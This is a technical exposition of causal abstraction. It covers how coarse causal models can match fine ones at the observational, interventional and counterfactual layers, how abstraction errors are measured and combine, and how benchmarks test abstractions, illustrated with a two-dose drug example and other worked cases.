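A coarse model can correctly predict observations but not the effects of interventions. It can also predict both correctly and still be wrong about how people who received one treatment would have fared under another. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim therefore define faithfulness separately for each question.

### Three kinds of question about one drug

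The main example is a cancer drug given in two doses, a month apart. Half of the patients are wealthy. Wealthy patients take the first dose with probability 0.8, and those who take it also take the second with probability 0.8. In every other case, the probability of taking a dose is 0.2. Patients recover with probability 0.9 if they are wealthy and take both doses, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

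The coarse model has two variables: X, whether the patient took both doses, and Y, whether the patient recovered. Of the patients who choose to take both doses, 85% recover, because about 94% are wealthy. If doctors gave everyone both doses, only half of the patients would be wealthy, and 50% would recover.

Xia and Bareinboim first consider a coarse model in which X affects Y and nothing influences both. It matches all the observational data, but it predicts that 85% would recover if everyone took both doses.

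We can build a second coarse model that gets this right. In it, 10% of patients recover whatever they take, others need both doses to recover, and the rest never recover, so the drug never harms anyone. The model matches the data and the effects of setting X to 0 or 1 if 75% of the patients who choose both doses and 22% of the other patients need both doses to recover. In the detailed model, however, a random factor reverses the outcome for 10% of patients. Wealthy patients with this factor, who make up 5% of all patients, recover only if they don't take both doses.

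| Quantity | Detailed model | First coarse model | Second coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who choose both doses | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Recovery if everyone takes both doses | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Share of patients who would recover only without both doses | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0 |

The three rows correspond to the three layers of questions that Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. To compare the models on a question, Xia and Bareinboim replace each high-level variable with its group of low-level variables and sum the probabilities of the low-level outcomes that tau maps to the high-level outcome. The coarse model is consistent for that question if it gives the same probability. It is consistent at a layer if this holds for every question at that layer that tau can translate, including every low-level way of carrying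 out an intervention.

Some low-level questions can't be translated into the coarse model. For example, if a coarse model of nutrition records only calories, 5 grams of carbohydrate and 5 grams of protein both count as 20 calories, so the model can't give the probability that a dish contains 5 grams of carbohydrate.

Consistency at the counterfactual layer is almost the same as constructive abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim prove that two models have this consistency exactly when one can replace each with a counterfactually equivalent model so that the new coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the new fine one. The replacement may be needed because constructive abstraction also restricts contexts that have probability zero.

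### The same data can require different coarse models

Suppose nobody recorded wealth. In a rival detailed model, wealth influences who takes the drug but has no effect on recovery. Anyone who takes both doses recovers with probability 0.853, and everyone else with probability 0.1. This model produces the same records of doses and recoveries as the original.

A faithful coarse model of the original must predict 0.5 for do(X = 1), while a faithful coarse model of the rival must predict 0.853. As with the two models of Cheryl's mornings, more records of the same kind can't show which prediction is right.

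The abstract causal hierarchy theorem in *Neural Causal Abstractions* generalizes this. It covers low-level models that satisfy the abstract invariance condition, so that merged states have the same effects. For almost all of them, some coarse model matches at a lower layer but not at a higher one. The proof has three steps:

- Applying tau to the low-level equations gives a coarse model that is faithful at every layer.
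- Any other coarse model matches the low-level model at a given layer exactly when it matches this faithful one.
- The problem is now about two coarse models with the same variables, and Bareinboim and colleagues had already proved that agreement at one layer almost never guarantees agreement at the next.

Xia and Bareinboim also state the theorem informally, claiming that a coarse model that matches at a lower layer will almost never match at a higher one. This is stronger than what they prove, which is that lower-layer data can't guarantee a match. The theorem doesn't show that a particular model is likely to be wrong, since its builder may know more than the data contain.

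### What a causal graph adds

One kind of additional knowledge is a causal graph over the coarse variables. For the drug, the graph has an arrow from X to Y and a dashed line between them representing a hidden common cause.

This graph is correct, but it doesn't determine the drug's effect. Xia and Bareinboim give two coarse models that fit both the graph and the data, in which 29% of patients took both doses and recovered, and 66% did not take both doses. The recovery rate under do(X = 1) is 0.95 in the first model, where all of the 66% would recover if given both doses, and 0.29 in the second, where none of them would. Both models predict a recovery rate of about 0.36 if nobody takes both doses, so the drug looks highly effective in the first and harmful in the second.

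A graph helps only if the researcher has good reason to leave out each missing line. Leaving out the dashed line here would give a single answer, 0.853, which is wrong.

Adding wealth to the coarse model solves the problem. Among patients who took both doses, 90% of the wealthy and 10% of the others recovered. Since half of all patients are wealthy, the effect is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The detailed equations also yield a faithful coarse model without wealth, but observational data can't identify it. So a variable may be necessary for learning a coarse model even if the model doesn't need it for its predictions.

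Xia and Bareinboim prove that the coarse graph and data determine the answer to a low-level question exactly when they determine the answer to its high-level translation. Researchers can therefore use standard methods of causal inference on the coarse variables alone. The paper's method trains two neural networks that are consistent with the graph and fit the data, one to maximize the answer and the other to minimize it. If the two answers differ, the method reports failure. With perfect training, the answers for the drug would be 0.95 and 0.29 without wealth, and both would be 0.5 with wealth included. The data can also include experiments, and a randomized trial of both doses would answer the question directly.

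### Cluster graphs

The graphs in this example are cluster graphs, which Anand and colleagues introduced in 2023. To build one, we divide the low-level variables into groups. We draw an arrow from one group to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second, and a dashed line between them if a hidden factor affects a variable in each.

The graph must not contain a cycle, which rules out some groupings. If the morning temperature affects the heating and the heating affects the evening temperature, we can't put the two temperatures in one group, because arrows would then run both ways between temperature and heating.

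An arrow from one group to another in a cluster graph means only that at least one variable in the first group directly affects a variable in the second. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, since it means that none does. The graph doesn't show how variables within a group affect one another, and it contains no probabilities, so many models share it, including the two that give 0.95 and 0.29.

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, connect these graphs to maps between values. A graph implies equalities and inequalities between probabilities, such as that observing X and setting X give the same distribution of Y. The graph is consistent with the detailed model if they all hold in that model when each coarse variable is replaced by its group of detailed variables. Cluster graphs always meet this condition for interventions.

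Schooltink and Zennaro then show that cluster graphs correspond to abstractions that use every low-level variable and never merge values. For example, a cluster graph can combine carbohydrate, fat and protein into one variable, but that variable still records all three amounts. They also introduce partial cluster graphs, which cover abstractions that drop some variables but keep all the values of the others distinct.

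Knowing the graph therefore doesn't justify replacing the three amounts with calories. In an extreme case from *Neural Causal Abstractions*, body mass index depends on protein but not on carbohydrate or fat, so 20 grams of protein and 20 grams of carbohydrate affect it differently even though they have the same calories. Without information about the equations, keeping every value separate is the only choice guaranteed to be safe.

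Merging values can also make a graph misleading, even when all of the coarse model's predictions are correct. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, give a numerical example that we can illustrate with guests at a party. Zero, two or four guests come as couples, and one more may come alone. The detailed model contains the total number of guests, while the coarse model records only whether the total is odd or even. Adding a couple doesn't change which it is, so the coarse model correctly has no arrow from couples to the total. But it would be wrong to conclude from the missing arrow that couples don't affect the number of guests.

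### Combining partial models

Often nobody has a detailed model of the whole system. Suppose an ecologist wants to know how hunting and predators affect deer and squirrels. One existing model covers hunting, berries, deer and squirrels, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels.

Schooltink and Zennaro map each model into part of a coarse model with variables for hunting, predators, deer and squirrels. The number of predators is the sum of the numbers of wolves and eagles, and the number of deer is the sum of the numbers of the two deer species. They call such a map an embedding. It is like an abstraction but need not cover every variable in the coarse model. For the variables it does cover, the coarse graph must preserve which ones affect which, directly or through omitted variables, and which share common causes.

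Several coarse models may be consistent with all the partial ones. Suppose X, Y and Z are fair coin tosses, and one study measures X and Y while another measures Y and Z. If X and Y are unrelated, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z could still be either unrelated or always equal. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the combined distributions are unique if the partial models together cover every arrow and every hidden common cause in the coarse model.

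They also use embeddings to merge simulated datasets of 2,000 and 4,000 samples. They measure how far the estimated joint distribution of deer and squirrels is from the true one by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The estimate from the merged data had a divergence of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for the smaller dataset and 0.77 for the larger one. They attribute the improvement to the additional samples, but sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger dataset did worse than the smaller one.

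Their other proposed use is riskier. Neither dataset includes both hunting and predators, so they fill in the missing values from similar samples and estimate how hunting and predators are related. In the simulation, the two are independent, but both reduce the number of deer. Matching samples by their numbers of deer and squirrels can therefore make hunting and predators appear related when they aren't.

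### Moving results to another population

The estimate that the drug would cure 50% of patients applies where half of them are wealthy. In a region where only 10% are wealthy, giving everyone both doses would cure 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A coarse model that includes wealth needs only the new proportion to make this correction, but one that omits wealth can't make it, even if it was completely faithful for the original population.

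Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, treat this problem as abstraction without simplification. The source and target populations have models with the same variables, graph and interventions, but some known mechanisms differ. The map translates outcomes in the source into outcomes in the target, and it may do so at random. They define four increasingly strict relations:

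- **Observational consistency:** some map turns the source's undisturbed distribution into the target's.
- **Per-intervention consistency:** such a map exists for each intervention, but different interventions may need different maps.
- **Interventional consistency:** a single map works for all the allowed interventions.
- **Constructive interventional consistency:** the single map also translates each variable separately and doesn't alter variables whose mechanisms are the same in both populations.

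The first two relations hold between any two such models, because a map can ignore the source outcome and draw an outcome at random from the target distribution. Only the last two show that the models have anything in common.

To see how the last one can fail, suppose that 60% of patients in a city recover with or without a therapy, while in the countryside the therapy raises recovery from 50% to 70%. If nothing influences both who gets the therapy and who recovers, rural records are enough to answer every question about the therapy's effects there. But no map that translates recovery separately from treatment can work, because it would have to turn the same 60% into 50% for untreated patients and 70% for treated ones. Felekis and colleagues use the term "compatibility gap" for the difference between answering each question and having one map that answers them all.

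When no exact map exists, the method finds the best approximate one and uses its error to calculate an interval for the target's answer. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true answer if the target differs from the source by no more than an assumed amount. This works even without data from the target, but the guarantee then depends on choosing that amount correctly. In tests on simulated data and one real ecological dataset, the intervals always contained the true answer. However, some of the more general intervals were too wide to be informative.

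### Faithfulness for a named set of queries

Felekis and colleagues also define a weaker condition that requires the map to work only for a chosen list of queries. Each query specifies an intervention and the variables whose outcomes matter. The condition guarantees correct answers to the listed queries, but not necessarily to others.

Asking about fewer outcomes makes a wider range of coarse models acceptable. For example, total cholesterol can be a suitable variable if the only outcome of interest is heart disease, but not if the model must also answer questions about a second disease that depends on HDL.

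Correct answers to the listed queries don't always determine the answers to new ones. If a model correctly predicts that a drug will cure 50% of patients and cause side effects in 50%, the share who recover without side effects could still be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Whoever writes the list, for example as part of a safety specification, has to include that share as a separate query. Harm to individuals also needs its own query. The second coarse model of the cancer drug passes any test based on recovery rates, but it is wrong about the 5% of patients who would recover only without both doses.

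The list also limits which plans can be evaluated. A coarse model that omits wealth can correctly predict that giving everyone both doses would cure 50% of patients. Giving both doses only to wealthy patients would also cure 50%, with half as much of the drug, but someone using that model could not describe this plan.

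## Approximate abstraction and how errors combine

Coarse models are rarely exactly right, even about a short list of questions. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, and Chalupka and colleagues' El Niño model only approximates the climate. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a measure of a coarse model's error and examine how that error changes when a modeller combines an approximation with an exact abstraction.

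### Four measures of error

Suppose the smoke from the two power stations, W₁ and W₂ units a day, now drifts to a single town. The second station is in the same valley as the town. On 99% of days, the town's pollution is P = W₁ + W₂. On the other 1%, cold air traps the second station's smoke, and P = W₁ + 11W₂. The coarse model has only two variables, total emissions W = W₁ + W₂ and pollution P, with the equation P = W.

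A regulator can set total emissions to 2 by setting the two stations to (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The coarse model predicts pollution of 2 in each case, which is right on ordinary days. When the air traps smoke, the true values are 2, 12 and 22, so the errors are 0, 10 and 20.

To define error in general, we need a metric d, which gives the distance between any two high-level states. Here it is the difference in pollution. The error in context u under the low-level intervention i is

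e(u, i) = d(tau(M_L(u, i)), M_H(tau_U(u), omega(i)))

As before, tau_U matches low-level contexts to high-level ones. Beckers and colleagues use whichever matching makes the overall error smallest. In this example the coarse model has only one context, so only one matching is possible.

They summarize these errors in four ways. The table applies each to the trapped smoke and to another town's coarse model, which is wrong by 0.2 every day, whatever the stations do. The threshold β is 5. For the last row, suppose the regulator's order leads to (2, 0) with probability 0.9, (1, 1) with probability 0.09 and (0, 2) with probability 0.01.

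| Measure | Formula | Trapped smoke | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Largest e(u, i) over all i and u | 20 | 0.2 |
| Average over contexts | Largest value, over all i, of Σ_u P(u) e(u, i) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of an error of at least β | Largest value, over all i, of P(e(u, i) ≥ β) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average over implementations | Largest value, over all high-level k, of Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i given k) e(u, i) | 0.011 | 0.2 |

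The average over contexts is the same for the two models, although only one of them can predict 2 when the pollution is 22. If we also average over implementations, using an intervention distribution, the model that ignores trapped smoke looks about 18 times better than the other. The threshold measure identifies the model with serious errors, but not how serious they are. If each unit of trapped smoke counted 1,001 times instead of 11, the worst error would be 2,000 and the threshold measure would still be 0.01.

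Beckers and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that abstractions are often meant to exclude rare low-level cases. Averaging suits someone who wants good predictions on most days, but not someone who has to rule out pollution of 22.

The averages also depend on probabilities that can change. If the air trapped smoke on 10% of days, the average over contexts would rise from 0.2 to 2, even though both models' equations would stay the same. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) deals with this by combining errors over a chosen set of environments as well as over interventions. If the set contains every probability of trapped smoke from 1% to 10%, the worst error across the set is 2.

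Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose the metric, since researchers care about different variables. In one of their examples, each variable has a weight, and errors in a variable with weight zero don't count. A metric is also symmetric, so predicting 2 when the pollution is 22 counts the same as predicting 22 when it is 2.

The worst-case error is zero exactly when the coarse model is a tau-abstraction. The average error over contexts can be positive even when the two models' probabilities match under every allowed intervention, although Beckers and colleagues state that it is zero in exactly that case. For example, the model that merged two pills curing opposite halves of all patients predicts the right cure rate for both. But to compute the average error, we must match each patient with one high-level context, which gives the same outcome for both pills and is therefore wrong about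 one of them. If being wrong about a cure counts as an error of 1, the average error is at least 1/2 for at least one of the pills.

### Approximating before or after abstracting

A modeller can first find an exact abstraction and then simplify the coarse equations. If the simplified equations are always within α of the exact coarse ones, the simplified model has a worst-case error of at most α, because the exact coarse model's predictions match the low-level model's after tau is applied.

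The modeller can also approximate first. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a physicist pretends that gas particles collide elastically and without friction, and then replaces their kinetic energy with temperature. Now α is a distance between low-level states, and tau can stretch or shrink it. The final error is at most kα, where k is the largest ratio, over the allowed interventions and contexts, between

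- the distance between the two low-level models' predictions after applying tau, and
- the distance between those predictions before applying tau.

For example, suppose an approximate model of 1,000 variables gets each one wrong by 0.01. If the coarse model keeps their sum, its error can be as large as 10. If it keeps their average, the error is at most 0.01. When we measure low-level distance by the largest difference in any one variable, α is 0.01, and k is up to 1,000 for the sum and 1 for the average. With Euclidean distance, α is about 0.32, and k is about 32 for the sum and 0.032 for the average. Each map has the same kα under both distances, so k alone is a poor measure of how harmful a map is.

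The sum is wrong by 10 only if all the errors have the same sign. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the sum would typically be wrong by about 0.3. But a simplification that leaves out a force or a cost often biases every variable in the same direction.

Calculating k requires the predictions of the true low-level model, which the modeller may have replaced because it was too hard to run. The modeller can instead use the largest factor by which tau stretches the distance between any two low-level states, which depends only on tau and the metrics. For some maps, this factor has no upper limit. Suppose tau records only whether a total exceeds 100, as 1 or 0. Totals of 99.995 and 100.005 differ by 0.01, but tau gives them values that differ by 1, so the ratio is 100. The ratio grows without limit as totals on either side of 100 get closer together. A coarse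 model with yes-or-no variables can therefore give the wrong answer because of an arbitrarily small low-level error.

### Errors that no single step explains

Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction cannot always be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. When such a split exists, we can attribute all of the error either to the coarse equations or to the detailed ones.

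A simplified version of their first counterexample has two lamps, both off. Someone can switch either lamp on or off without affecting the other. The coarse model records only whether the lamps differ, and predicts they never do. Setting one lamp translates to doing nothing in the coarse model, because the other lamp could still match it or differ from it.

The coarse model is wrong when someone turns on one lamp. New coarse equations can't correct it, because the model makes only one prediction for doing nothing, while the lamps match in some of the corresponding low-level cases and differ in others. If we changed the low-level equations instead to make the coarse model exact, each lamp would have to copy the other whenever someone set that other lamp. The lamps would then depend on each other, and Beckers and colleagues consider only models without such cycles.

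In their second counterexample, only one of the two repairs fails. The detailed model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. As in the heating example for cluster graphs, these can stand for the morning temperature, the heating and the evening temperature. The coarse model combines the two temperatures into one variable, with an arrow from it to the heating. We can't repair the coarse model, because an exact one would also need an arrow back, which would create a cycle. But we can change the detailed model so that the evening temperature depends on the weather instead of the heating. The coarse model is then an exact abstraction of it.

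Beckers and colleagues then state a theorem for constructive maps, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. According to the theorem, we can always alter the low-level equations to make the coarse model exact, and we can find the altered equations in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts. For maps in general, they show only that we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

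The two lamps are a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The map is constructive because both lamps are in the group of the only high-level variable, but no altered model without cycles exists. The proof uses one standard low-level state for each high-level state, such as "both lamps off" for "the lamps match". This state can contradict the intervention, for example by having both lamps off after someone has turned one on. The construction works if every allowed intervention sets either all the variables in a group or none of them.

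Even then, the altered model can be very different from the original. In the referendum, for example, if the coarse model predicts 20 "yes" votes in a group, the altered model can make the group's first 20 members vote "yes" and the rest vote "no". The coarse model is exact for these invented voters, even if it describes the real ones badly. The theorem puts no limit on the distance between the two low-level models, and its construction doesn't use the original equations. So a small abstraction error doesn't imply that the coarse model is an exact abstraction of a nearly correct detailed one.

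### Chains of approximate abstractions

When modellers simplify in several steps, they want the total error to be no more than the sum of the steps' errors. Rischel and Weichwald show that this fails for the KL divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x.

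In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect a room's temperature, which ranges from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. Both keep the rest of the model as accurate as possible. With both air conditioners set to 100, the divergence is 0.22 between the original and the first simplification, and 0.39 between the first and the second. But the divergence between the original and the second is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The chance of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model and about 1.2% in the final one, based on their equations, although they report 0.01%. They also prove that the divergence of each step can be as small as we like while that of the whole chain is as large as we like.

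They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Imagine tossing a fair coin and drawing an outcome from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information that the outcome gives about the coin. If m is the average of p and q, it equals

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The distance is the square root of this. For the air conditioners, the steps have distances of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has a distance of 0.37, which is less than the sum of the steps' distances, 0.42.

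To find the error of an abstraction, Rischel and Weichwald take each high-level intervention and draw a low-level implementation from the modeller's intervention distribution. They run the low-level model, apply tau, and measure the distance between the resulting distribution and the high-level prediction. The error is the largest such distance over all high-level interventions. For abstractions from A to B and from B to C, they prove that

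error(A to C) ≤ error(A to B) + error(B to C)

The proof relies on two properties of the distance. Going from p to q by way of a third distribution is never shorter than going directly, and applying the same map to two distributions never increases the distance between them. The second property means the step from B to C can't magnify an error made in the step from A to B.

Errors based on a metric, like those of Beckers and colleagues, don't always have the second property. Rischel and Weichwald note that the chain bound still holds for them if every map is short, meaning it never increases distances. If the second map can stretch distances by a factor of up to K, the same argument gives a bound of K times the first error plus the second error. Suppose the first step gets each of 1,000 variables wrong by 0.01, and the second step adds them up and has its own error of 0.5. The total error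 can then be 10.5.

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the factor K by ignoring the size of errors. If one model predicts a temperature of exactly 20 and another predicts exactly 20.01, the distance between them is the maximum possible, the same as if the second predicted exactly 80. In the trapped-smoke example, if the regulator always chooses (0, 2), the distance is about 0.06 whether pollution on the bad days is 22 or 2,002.

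Rischel and Weichwald object that choosing a metric requires the modeller to decide how important the high-level variables are before deciding whether to use them. They also object that if the modeller already knows what the model is for, it would be better to test the actions chosen using it. These are good reasons to use their distance when comparing models for general use. They are weaker reasons when the purpose is to keep a known quantity below a limit, because then the size of an error matters and it may not be possible to test every action.

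The chain bound also helps when nobody has a perfect low-level model. If the best available model is within ε of reality, a coarse model with error δ relative to it is within ε + δ of reality. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that would measure ε. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real world or sample a result from the model. The second player sees the result and states a probability that it is real. The better the second player can do, the further the model is from reality. The argument is informal, and it requires that people carry out each high-level intervention as the modeller specified.

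### Disputes about which measures compose

In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) define four errors using the Jensen–Shannon distance and prove the chain bound for all of them. Interventional consistency compares the two models' high-level predictions after a low-level intervention. Information loss translates the high-level prediction back to the low level and compares it with the low-level model's prediction. The other two errors start from a high-level intervention and give equal weight to all its low-level implementations.

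They measure information loss because a model can be perfectly consistent but useless. For example, a coarse model with only one possible state has zero consistency error because it never predicts anything that could be wrong. In one simulation, they replaced part of a detailed health model with an abstraction and predicted the probability of a car accident for people made to smoke or not to smoke.

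| Model | Accident probability, no smoking | Accident probability, smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Abstraction with the lowest consistency error | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Abstraction with the lowest information loss | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The chain bound is only an upper limit, because a later step can cancel an earlier error. If the first step changes an equation and the second changes it back, the whole chain has no error.

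Zennaro and colleagues also prove that we can't always combine results about separate interventions within a single abstraction. Suppose a stairwell light has two switches, each up or down with equal probability, and is on when exactly one switch is up. A coarse model keeps both switches but predicts that the light is on half the time, whatever their positions. This is correct if someone sets only one switch, since the other is still random, but wrong if someone sets both. Results about successive steps in a causal path can also fail to combine. If the second switch automatically copies the first, the coarse model can be right about the first switch's effect on the second and the second's effect on the light. But the light is now always off when someone sets only the first switch, and the coarse model still predicts that it is on half the time.

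Beckers and colleagues criticize an older measure, the structural intervention distance, for a similar reason. This distance counts the pairs of variables where setting one affects the other differently in the two models, so it misses differences that appear only when an intervention sets several variables at once.

Méloux and colleagues write that the way Zennaro and colleagues handle random models prevents valid abstractions from composing, and that their own average error doesn't have this problem. For chains, this criticism conflicts with the bound that Zennaro and colleagues prove, which implies that chaining two steps with zero error gives zero error. The failures that Zennaro and colleagues do prove occur in the stairwell kind of combination. An average error can miss those failures too unless it includes interventions on several variables at once, which the error used by Méloux and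 colleagues does.

The average error of approximate abstractions adds up along a chain only if the probabilities of interventions at different levels are compatible. Suppose the first step is exact and the second is wrong by 10 for one of 100 interventions. If all 100 are equally likely, the second step's average error is 0.1. But if nearly every low-level intervention translates to the one the second step gets wrong, the average error of the whole chain is nearly 10.

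The choice of distance matters for averages as well. Méloux and colleagues mention squared error as an option, but if two steps each add 1 to a prediction, each step has a squared error of 1 and the chain has a squared error of 4, more than the two combined. They also report that methods by Kekić and colleagues (2023) and Zhu and colleagues (2024) average the KL divergence over interventions, which makes it easier to estimate from samples. With such a method, a low score for each step doesn't guarantee a low score for the chain, so one has to compare the final model directly with the original. Lorenz and Tull leave an approximate version of their compositional theory to future work.

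## Testing and learning abstractions

A coarse model usually has too many allowed interventions to compare it with the detailed model under every one, so testers use a sample. Methods that learn coarse models from simulations also sample interventions.

### A benchmark with known answers

Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures of a coarse model's validity on ten simulated systems. For each system, they wrote a detailed model, a coarse model known to be correct and a map between the two, then deliberately introduced an error.

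| System | Detailed model | Coarse model | One deliberate fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 randomly moving particles | Heat equation on 50 cells | Heat does not spread |
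| Heat on a surface | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Heat spreads ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Standard grid model of magnetism | Neighbors influence each other twice as strongly |
| Neural network | Transformer compiled from a short program | The program, which ranks numbers by size | Reversed ranking |
| Fruit fly embryo | Gene network across six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbors | Map points to cells that are not neighbors |
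| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

Some measures compare only the outputs for ordinary inputs. Others compare how strongly each input affects the output, or what information the two models' states carry. The rest compare the models under interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure should score a valid model at 0.10 or less and a broken one at 0.15 or more.

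Measures based on causal abstraction separated valid from broken models best, and they applied to every system. Many other measures applied to only a few systems or gave valid models high errors. The comparison was not entirely fair, since Méloux and colleagues say they computed one of the weak performers, the Sobol indices, from too few samples. They also chose the two thresholds after seeing the results and designed both the broken models and the measure that did best.

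### The Causal Abstraction Error

That measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages the distance e(u, i) between the two models' predictions over randomly drawn contexts and interventions.

A tester can draw the interventions in two ways. Top-down sampling picks some coarse variables at random, picks values for them, and then picks a low-level intervention that produces those values. Bottom-up sampling picks a low-level intervention and uses tau to translate it into a coarse one. A perfect coarse model scores zero either way, but a tester may find a fault with one method and miss it with the other.

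Suppose a coarse model of the referendum is wrong only when all 33 members of a group vote "no". Top-down sampling picks each of the 34 possible totals of "yes" votes equally often, so it has a 95% chance of finding the fault within about 100 interventions on that group. Bottom-up sampling that sets each vote by a coin toss produces 33 "no" votes about once in 8.6 billion attempts. In the fruit fly model, top-down sampling also found added noise faster, needing 25 to 30 interventions.

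The Causal Abstraction Error also tests whether the unmapped variables, which the coarse model leaves out, have any influence. In some of the tests, Méloux and colleagues overwrite these variables with random values and change nothing in the coarse model. The two models still agree if the variables have no influence, and the error rises if they do.

This check can reject a model that is an exact transformation. The model of Cheryl's mornings that leaves out her potassium deficiency is exact as long as nobody acts on the deficiency. But if a tester sets the deficiency by a coin toss, her chance of a migraine rises from 0.26 to 0.5, while the coarse model still predicts 0.26. Rejecting the model makes sense only if something might later change her potassium level.

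The check also depends on how the modeller labels the omitted variables. In the adder, some wires carry intermediate results from one gate to the next, so overwriting them would make even a correct coarse model fail. Méloux and colleagues label such variables "internal" and exempt them from the check, so a modeller who wrongly gives a variable this label leaves it unchecked. In at least eight of the ten systems, every variable is either mapped or exempt, which leaves nothing to disturb. (Méloux and colleagues list the adder as one of the two exceptions, but they describe it as having no unmapped variables either.) Most of the evidence for the check therefore comes from a separate set of small experiments.

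### Six controlled failures

Each of these six experiments pairs a valid model with a broken one that looks the same in ordinary operation or fails only under particular interventions. The table also includes interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. It is computed by copying an internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts.

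| Fault | Causal Abstraction Error | Same, without disturbing unmapped variables | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted food supply changes the number of prey | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| An omitted backup path can switch the output on | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| The intermediate value is wrong, but a later equation compensates | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| A chain of causes replaces two separate effects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
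| The equation is wrong only for a state that never arises naturally | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Two separate effects replace a chain of causes | Detects | Detects | Misses |

None of the measures that ignore interventions detected these faults consistently.

The backup path is like a hidden feature of a door lock. In the coarse model, the lock opens if someone enters the right code. But the wiring also opens it if exactly one of two maintenance switches is on, and both are normally off. Someone who only tries codes will never discover this. Setting the switches at random reveals it whenever exactly one is on and the code is wrong.

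In the experiment with the wrong intermediate value, the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The coarse model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 into another run doesn't expose the fault, because it sets m to 10 in the true system and 15 in the coarse model, and z is 13 in both. Setting m to 9 in both models does expose it, because the true z is 12 and the coarse model predicts 9.

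In the experiment with the unreachable state, disturbing unmapped variables sometimes pushed the detailed system into unusual states even when the coarse model was valid. This raised the valid model's error and made the broken model harder to distinguish from it.

The score can also compare models that are only approximately right. For a thin gas at a suitable temperature, the average errors were:

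| Quantity computed from the other two | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of particles, as slightly more faithful than the ideal gas law in most conditions. In this table it does better only for pressure, and each score comes from ten samples. Its advantage is clearer as the gas gets denser. The ideal gas law's error rises steadily, while the van der Waals equation's error stays below 0.05 up to a higher density. Both equations fail once the density is about nine times its starting value.

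### How many tests are enough?

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect the broken model nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisy. To decide whether a measure had detected a fault, Méloux and colleagues compared its scores for the broken model with its scores for the valid one. Someone testing a new coarse model has no valid model to compare it with, so they must judge its score on its own.

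Thirty tests are enough when a fault affects many cases. "Or" and "exclusive or", for example, give different answers for a quarter of all pairs of bits. To study rarer faults, Méloux and colleagues used transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The broken coarse model was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in 1 of every ℓ random lists of length ℓ. For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of tests needed grew in proportion to ℓ and did not depend on the size of the network.

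We can calculate the number directly. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of cases and one failed test is enough to recognize it. The chance that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p when p is small.

Detecting a fault with 95% probability takes 29 tests if the fault affects 1 in 10 cases, 299 if it affects 1 in 100, and about three million if it affects one in a million. At one minute per test, three million tests would take more than five years on one computer. After 30 tests without a failure, one can rule out with 95% confidence only faults that affect more than about 10% of cases.

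Systematic or targeted tests can find a fault faster than random sampling. If a fault appears only when 20 switches are in one particular combination, trying each of the roughly 1.05 million combinations once is certain to find it. Random tests need about 3.1 million attempts for a 95% chance, because they repeat combinations. Testers can also target conditions they suspect. In the power station example, cold air traps smoke on only 1% of days, but a tester who runs the simulation only with cold air will see the error as soon as the valley station emits anything. Méloux and colleagues leave adaptive test selection to future work.

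The fraction p also depends on how the tester draws the cases. Suppose a coarse model greatly overrates one plan in a million. Random tests will probably miss the mistake, but a planner that searches the model for the best plan will tend to choose the overrated one.

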